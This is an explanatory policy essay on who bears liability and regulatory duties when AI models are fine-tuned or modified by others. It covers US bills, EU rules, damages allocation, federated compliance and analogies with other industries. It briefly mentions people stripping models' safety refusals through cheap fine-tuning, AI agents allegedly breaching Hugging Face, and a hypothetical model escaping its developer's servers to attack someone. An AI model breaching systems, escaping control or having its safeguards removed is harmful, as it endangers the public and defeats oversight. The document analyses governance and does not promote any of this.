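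The nonprofit's complaint against OpenAI relies on a California law in force since January 2026. The law, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It expressly covers modifiers, but it bars only that defence, so an original developer can still argue that a human modifier was responsible. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

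### Bills that would change the rules

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have had the Attorney General enforce its duty of reasonable care and given victims no right to sue. Its advantage over negligence law was that the state could have acted against an imminent threat before anyone was hurt.

#### The AI LEAD Act

The main federal proposal, the AI LEAD Act, would give victims a right to sue. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*, individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue developers of AI systems for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a product that is defective and unreasonably dangerous. The Act would also settle the argument about whether AI is a product.

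According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill's definition of "developer" includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system, even for personal use. A deployer, meaning whoever uses or operates the system, can also be liable if it substantially modifies or intentionally misuses the system. The French supplier could therefore face the same kinds of claim as the American company, however little compute it had used.

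According to the National Law Review, a deployer can ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. In the hospital example, the start-up could ask to be dismissed from the case because the American company meets those conditions, even though the start-up chose an uncensored model to give health advice. A court might well refuse, but the rule pushes claims towards the original developer, who is usually the easiest to find and the most able to pay.

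The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, if the victim sued afterwards. According to the National Law Review, this could be unfair and raise constitutional problems. Retroactive liability would be particularly hard on developers of open models, who can't withdraw weights they published years ago under different rules.

The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*, and in August 2026 PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it as introduced. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. The idea is likely to return, as several senators from both parties called on 30 September for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for the models' misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

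Illinois bill SB 3502 uses the same definition of a developer. It excludes businesses with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users from its definition of deployers. A small start-up that only used someone else's model would benefit from this exclusion, but it might lose that benefit if it modified the model, because the definition of a developer covers anyone who substantially modifies a system.

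#### Proposals to shield developers

Another 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect frontier developers from liability for mass-casualty and similar harms if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published the reports but was careless in releasing a model would therefore not be liable to the victims of an attack. OpenAI supported the bill.

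*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a narrower shield for developers that join a private oversight scheme, covering only tort claims for harm from users' misuse. Developers would remain liable for breaching statutes and for harm from their own use of a model, for instance if it escaped from their servers and attacked someone. The paper also suggests an alternative to full protection, in which the developer would receive a favourable presumption that a victim could rebut.

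Such a shield would give developers a strong reason to accept oversight. But victims would lose claims because of a bargain they had no part in. The rebuttable presumption is fairer, since a victim with good evidence of carelessness could still win.

### When the modifier is missing or has no money

People who favour developer liability argue that a developer is in the best position to prevent severe harm, because it chooses the training data, can test the model before anyone else has it, and decides whether to publish the weights. It can also buy insurance and spread the cost across its customers. The prospect of a $50 million judgment won't deter an anonymous modifier who has only $5,000, since a court can't collect more than that.

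Their opponents say that the person who did wrong should pay, and that liability for strangers' acts would end open release. A company that sells access to a hosted model can raise its price to cover expected claims, but one that gives its weights away earns nothing from each download, and any download could lead to a lawsuit. An insurer would also have little to base a premium on, because the developer can't see what people do with the model. Universities and small developers would probably stop publishing first, while the largest companies could afford to continue.

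This objection is persuasive against a rule that makes developers pay for every misuse, but much weaker against negligence, under which a developer that took reasonable precautions owes nothing. But a developer can't be sure in advance what a jury will consider reasonable, and even a successful defense costs money. Williams and colleagues suggest that policymakers could clarify how tort law applies to modifiers instead of imposing new regulation on them. Clearer standards for original developers would also reduce uncertainty.

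The principle that the wrongdoer should pay works well when the modifier is an identifiable company like Cursor. When the modifier is anonymous, the principle in practice leaves the victim to bear the loss. How much the original developer must cover depends on each state's rule for dividing damages.

Suppose an American patient wins $1 million in a negligence case like the hospital example. Medical bills and lost earnings account for $600,000, and pain and suffering for $400,000. The jury assigns 20% of the fault to the original developer and 80% to the anonymous user and the start-up, which has gone bankrupt.

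| Rule | Original developer pays | Patient goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| California: full economic losses, own share of the rest | $680,000 | $320,000 |
| Any defendant can owe the full amount | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Making a developer pay all the damages when it was only a fifth at fault seems unfair, but leaving an injured patient with a fifth of the damages seems worse. If the developer was careless, it is more reasonable for the developer to bear the risk that the others can't pay, because, unlike the patient, it could have avoided the loss. Some states already take this view when the absent wrongdoer committed a deliberate crime, and don't let a careless defendant reduce its share by blaming the criminal.

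A developer that took every reasonable precaution is not liable in negligence, so it owes the patient nothing unless the model was legally defective. A law that made the developer pay regardless would compensate the patient. But if no safeguard could have prevented the harm, the law would do little to make the model safer and could only discourage its release.

Liability also works less well as the harm gets larger. An established developer can pay $1 million in damages, but a biological attack could cause losses far beyond what any developer or its insurer could cover. A company that would go bankrupt at $10 billion in damages has no additional financial reason to prevent $100 billion in damages, and a small developer would go bankrupt at a much lower amount.

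## Proposals for sharing duties along the chain

A lawsuit comes only after the harm, and it gains the victim little if the modifier is anonymous or bankrupt. Most reform proposals therefore concern duties that apply before any harm occurs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why no single company can fulfil all of these duties. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while the firms that adapt models for risky settings are often smaller and less technically capable.

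Ideally, a duty falls on someone who has the information it requires, can act on that information and is within the regulator's reach. In the hospital example, nobody meets all three conditions for the uncensored model. The anonymous user knows what changed, but the regulator can't reach them. The American company is easy to find but can't alter other people's copies.

Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) proposes allocating duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. These principles mostly agree when the developer hosts the fine-tuning, because the developer keeps control of the modified model and, as *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes, charges for both the training and the later use. The principles conflict when the weights are open. Teichmann defends lighter duties for open developers by arguing that they have given up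 control. But these developers still have more expertise than most modifiers, and they chose to give up control.

### Three options for regulators

Williams and colleagues compare three policies that a government could use alone or in combination. It could put duties on modifiers, make original developers deal with the risks of other people's modifications, or pass no new rules and rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

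| Option | Information | Ability to act | Regulator's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on modifiers | They know what they changed, but often little about the original | Good if they hold the weights, limited through an API | Good for established firms, poor for anonymous or foreign individuals |
| Duties on original developers | They know the model, but can't foresee every change | Good before release and while they host the model | Good, since there are few of them |
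| Guidance and existing law | Better if both sides choose to share it | Depends on who is willing | None over modifications, though victims can sue |

Placing duties directly on modifiers lets a regulator intervene against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. With even a simple duty to register, the regulator would know who the modifiers are.

The case for regulating original developers is partly economic. Hacker and Holweg apply the least-cost avoider principle, which puts a duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and point out that one developer can then act at the source instead of a thousand firms acting downstream. Rules are also easier to enforce against original developers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that these developers are few and powerful, whereas independent fine-tuners are harder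 to act against because models cross borders easily. But a developer is not the cheapest avoider of a problem it could not have predicted, such as a misprint in a French drug guideline.

A government can issue guidance without legislation and use it to try out a duty before making it compulsory. Courts might consult the guidance when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. But the people most likely to cause harm can ignore it.

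Williams and colleagues would start with guidance for both original developers and modifiers. Legislation that regulates original developers should require those developers to consider later modifications. Meanwhile, regulators should investigate whether modified models cause harm, and be ready to impose duties on a small group of modifiers if the other measures are not enough.

The EU has largely taken the step of regulating original developers, through its Code of Practice. Investigating harm will be harder, because regulators may not hear about it. The AI Act doesn't require providers of models without systemic risk to exchange information about serious incidents with the firms that build on or use those models (CERRE, 2025). Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.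 The lack of known cases is therefore a weak reason to postpone duties, especially for dangers that nobody can reverse once the weights are public.

### Which modifiers would owe duties

Williams and colleagues think a modifier should have duties only if its changes are likely to create an unacceptable risk and the duties would meaningfully reduce that risk. They sketch a test for finding such modifiers. The original model must already be subject to regulation, and at least one of the following must be true:

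- The modifier significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly.
- The modifier had another reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk. Signs include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute.

A modifier that meets the test would register with the authority and explain what it had changed and why. It would also have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had reduced the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting who could use the model. It could build on the original developer's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If that argument still held after the changes, the modifier wouldn't have to write a new one.

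Williams and colleagues suggest starting with a compute threshold of perhaps 10% of the one that brings original models under the rules. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP. The one-third rule gives about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the American company's model, 13 times as much. The French supplier used about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 1/2,500 of the lower figure, so it would still fall under both thresholds.

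Williams and colleagues also list many simpler criteria. A good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not include too many people. The table applies several of these criteria to three modifiers from earlier sections.

| Possible criterion | French supplier | Anonymous user | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many employees or high revenue | Probably not | No | Probably |
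| Controls the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Used more than 10^24 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| Trained on data about weapons of mass destruction | No | No | Presumably not |
| Deliberately altered safeguards | No | Yes | No sign of it |
| Greatly improved the model's abilities | Perhaps, on medical tasks | No | Yes, in programming |

Only the criterion about safeguards singles out the anonymous user, and it would miss Cursor, so combining several criteria makes sense. But requiring the original model to be regulated already leaves a gap. If that means regulated under the rules for systemic-risk models, Cursor would owe no duties, because Kimi K2.5 was probably below the 10^25 FLOP threshold when Cursor started training it. Legislators could close the gap with a condition like the one in the AI Office's April 2025 draft, which covered modifications that took a model over the threshold.

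The word "knowingly" is also a problem because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and a firm that doesn't test for this won't know it has happened. A careful firm that tests could therefore end up with more duties than a careless one. It would be better to require everyone who modifies a regulated model to run a short standard test. The original developer could supply it, since Williams and colleagues already want developers to recommend tests to modifiers.

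*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts Governor Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047, similarly suggests in a footnote that policymakers may want different duties for a model's initial developer and for a company that later modifies it. SB 53 has no separate duties for modifiers.

### The burden on small modifiers

The main objection to direct duties is that they would affect thousands of people who pose no serious danger. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and some would leave the market to larger companies. Others would ignore the law because they expected nobody to check. If many more firms had to write safety cases, there might also be too few experts to write good ones.

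The regulator would also struggle. At 1,700 working hours a year, one official would need about 170 years to spend just an hour on each of the roughly 290,000 derivatives of Qwen, Meta and Google models on Hugging Face.

Williams and colleagues reply that narrow criteria would spare most modifiers. This is convincing for ordinary businesses. Someone who trains a model to write insurance letters has no reason to remove its safeguards and won't use anywhere near 10^24 FLOP. Most hobbyists probably work with models too small for frontier rules. But Williams and colleagues concede that narrow criteria will miss some dangerous changes.

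The reply is less convincing on enforcement, because the safeguards criterion covers many of the people who are hardest to find. The duty would still be useful against companies that sell uncensored models under their own names, and it would give authorities a legal basis for acting against anyone else they could identify.

Exempting modifiers from duties also doesn't guarantee that they will avoid the work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that American software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which works badly when the users have no practical control. A contract could similarly require a small firm that fine-tunes through an API to prevent failures it has no means of examining.

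### Federated compliance

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", which would divide the work among the companies in the chain. The original developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks. The modifier would repeat those tests on its own version, add tests for the setting where people will use it, and examine the differences.

Their proposal would also replace the choice between full provider duties and none with graduated duties. A firm whose modification was substantial under their hybrid test would have to carry out a risk evaluation proportionate to the change before release. A firm that made a minor modification would only have to analyse the possible consequences internally and keep records. Small firms could use templates and follow established codes of conduct, but would remain fully liable for harm.

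#### An insurance chatbot

Hacker and Holweg give the example of a chatbot that assesses who is eligible for car insurance. The insurer fine-tunes a general model on its past decisions, which may contain old prejudices. The AI Act does not treat car insurance as high-risk, so its rules for high-risk systems would not cover this problem. The figures below are hypothetical.

Before training, the insurer runs a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis. Engineers often score each possible failure from 1 to 10 on the method's three scales and multiply the scores:

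priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

Unfair rejections might score 8 × 5 × 8 = 320, and wrong opening hours 2 × 4 × 2 = 16, so the insurer concentrates on discrimination. It writes 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in that one applicant has a foreign-sounding name, and counts the pairs in which the model rejects only one applicant.

| Version | Rejects only the foreign-sounding name | Rejects only the other name |
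|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain instructions | 21 | 19 |
| Base model, insurer's instructions | 24 | 20 |
| Fine-tuned model, insurer's instructions | 96 | 22 |

Chance could easily explain the small differences in the first two rows, but not the difference in the last row. The middle row, which is an addition to Hacker and Holweg's comparison, shows that the insurer's instructions did not cause the fault either. It almost certainly came from the fine-tuning data, which the insurer can correct before anyone applies.

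If the insurer skipped these tests and a rejected customer sues, an expert can still run the comparison, provided somebody has kept the exact base version. Hacker and Holweg would let the insurer recover the damages from the original developer if the base model discriminates in the same way. If the developer has replaced the model and kept no copy, neither company can prove much.

#### The database of models and modifications

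Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository in which developers deposit reference copies of their models, and a matching registry in which modifiers describe their changes. To encourage deposits, a new law could presume that the original developer was at fault if it had not deposited a copy. The developer could rebut that presumption with documents, or by letting a neutral third party examine the model in confidence.

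The repository would be cheap and useful for open models, since their weights are already public. It would be much riskier for closed models, because storing the world's most valuable weights in one place would create an obvious target for thieves. It would be safer for developers to keep their own copies under seal and let a court-appointed expert test them.

Even with a reference copy, the comparison can miss rare faults. If the base model makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 answers, 1,000 trials have a 90% chance of missing it.

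Federated compliance does well on information if the original developer cooperates, and it gives each test to a company that can act on the result. It does worst on reach, because an insurer with a reputation to protect might well join a voluntary registry, but the anonymous user would not.

### Drugs, aircraft and chemicals

Other industries have long had to decide who is responsible when someone modifies another company's product. Williams and colleagues search several of these industries for rules that AI regulators could borrow.

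#### Generic and altered drugs

A generic drug maker must prove to the regulator that its product is equivalent to the original, with the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength, but it doesn't have to repeat all the original research. A company that changes its own approved drug must notify the regulator of minor changes and get approval in advance for major ones. Whoever makes the change therefore has to show that it is safe.

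A modifier of an AI model could similarly show that its version meets the same safety benchmarks as the original. But a modifier, unlike a generic drug manufacturer, wants its product to differ from the original. Drug regulators can also compare how much of each drug reaches the blood, and nobody has a comparable measure for language models. Re-approval would make sense only if the original had needed approval, and neither the EU nor the American state laws require a licence to release a model.

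#### Aircraft modifications

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which shows that it meets safety rules. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to an aircraft it did not design needs a supplemental type certificate. It must test how the wingtips affect the whole aircraft, as well as whether the wingtips themselves are sound. Minor changes get lighter treatment, and a fundamental redesign may require a new type certificate.

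Aircraft certification is the best template for systemic-risk duties, because the modifier relies on the original certificate but answers for the effect of its change on the complete aircraft. The comparison fails on prediction, because engineers can calculate what new wingtips will do to an aircraft's weight and balance, whereas fine-tuning a model on one subject can unexpectedly change its behaviour on another. Authorities can also ground every aircraft with a faulty part, but they cannot withdraw every copy of a model.

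Aviation rules also specify which properties make a change major, while AI rules mostly don't. In its June 2026 report on high-risk systems, CERRE suggests that the AI Office publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU guidance already does for medical software. It also raises the possibility of periodically checking whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Such a check would work well for a company that keeps updating one product, but less well for a series of unconnected modifiers unless the law specified who had to add up their changes.

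#### Chemicals and food

EU suppliers of explosives precursors, such as ammonium nitrate, must report suspicious transactions and check that buyers have a legitimate purpose. American makers of food additives must give food producers directions for staying within safe limits. EU food businesses must record whom they bought from and whom they sold to, so that authorities can trace a contaminated ingredient.

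Checks on buyers, like those used for chemicals such as ammonium nitrate, suit developers that host fine-tuning. They fail for open weights because anyone who has downloaded a model can copy it for free, whereas a bomb-maker who needs more ammonium nitrate has to buy it again. Unusually large orders are a useful warning for chemical sellers, but the amount of fine-tuning data is a poor one because removing a model's refusals takes very little. Records like those kept in food supply chains would be easier to adapt to AI, since each modifier would only have to name the version it started from and describe what it changed.

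### Keeping information with the model

At present such records often disappear. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a documentation template for open models, designed on the assumption that people will modify and republish them repeatedly and that documentation will get lost or go out of date. The original developer doesn't reliably receive this information either, because the AI Act doesn't require modifiers to report their changes to the developer.

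Model hosts could do much of this work, and regulators can find them. Hacker and Holweg want hosts to have duties like those of online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, such as moderating content, publishing transparency reports and letting people flag harmful material. Legislators could also require hosts to ask every uploader which model they started from and whether they altered its safeguards.

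Some uploaders would lie, so the host would also have to test popular models itself. If an automatic refusal test took ten minutes on average, a host with 30 machines could check the roughly 44,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in about ten days. People who remove refusals from models could move to a site with no such rules, but far fewer users would probably find their models there.
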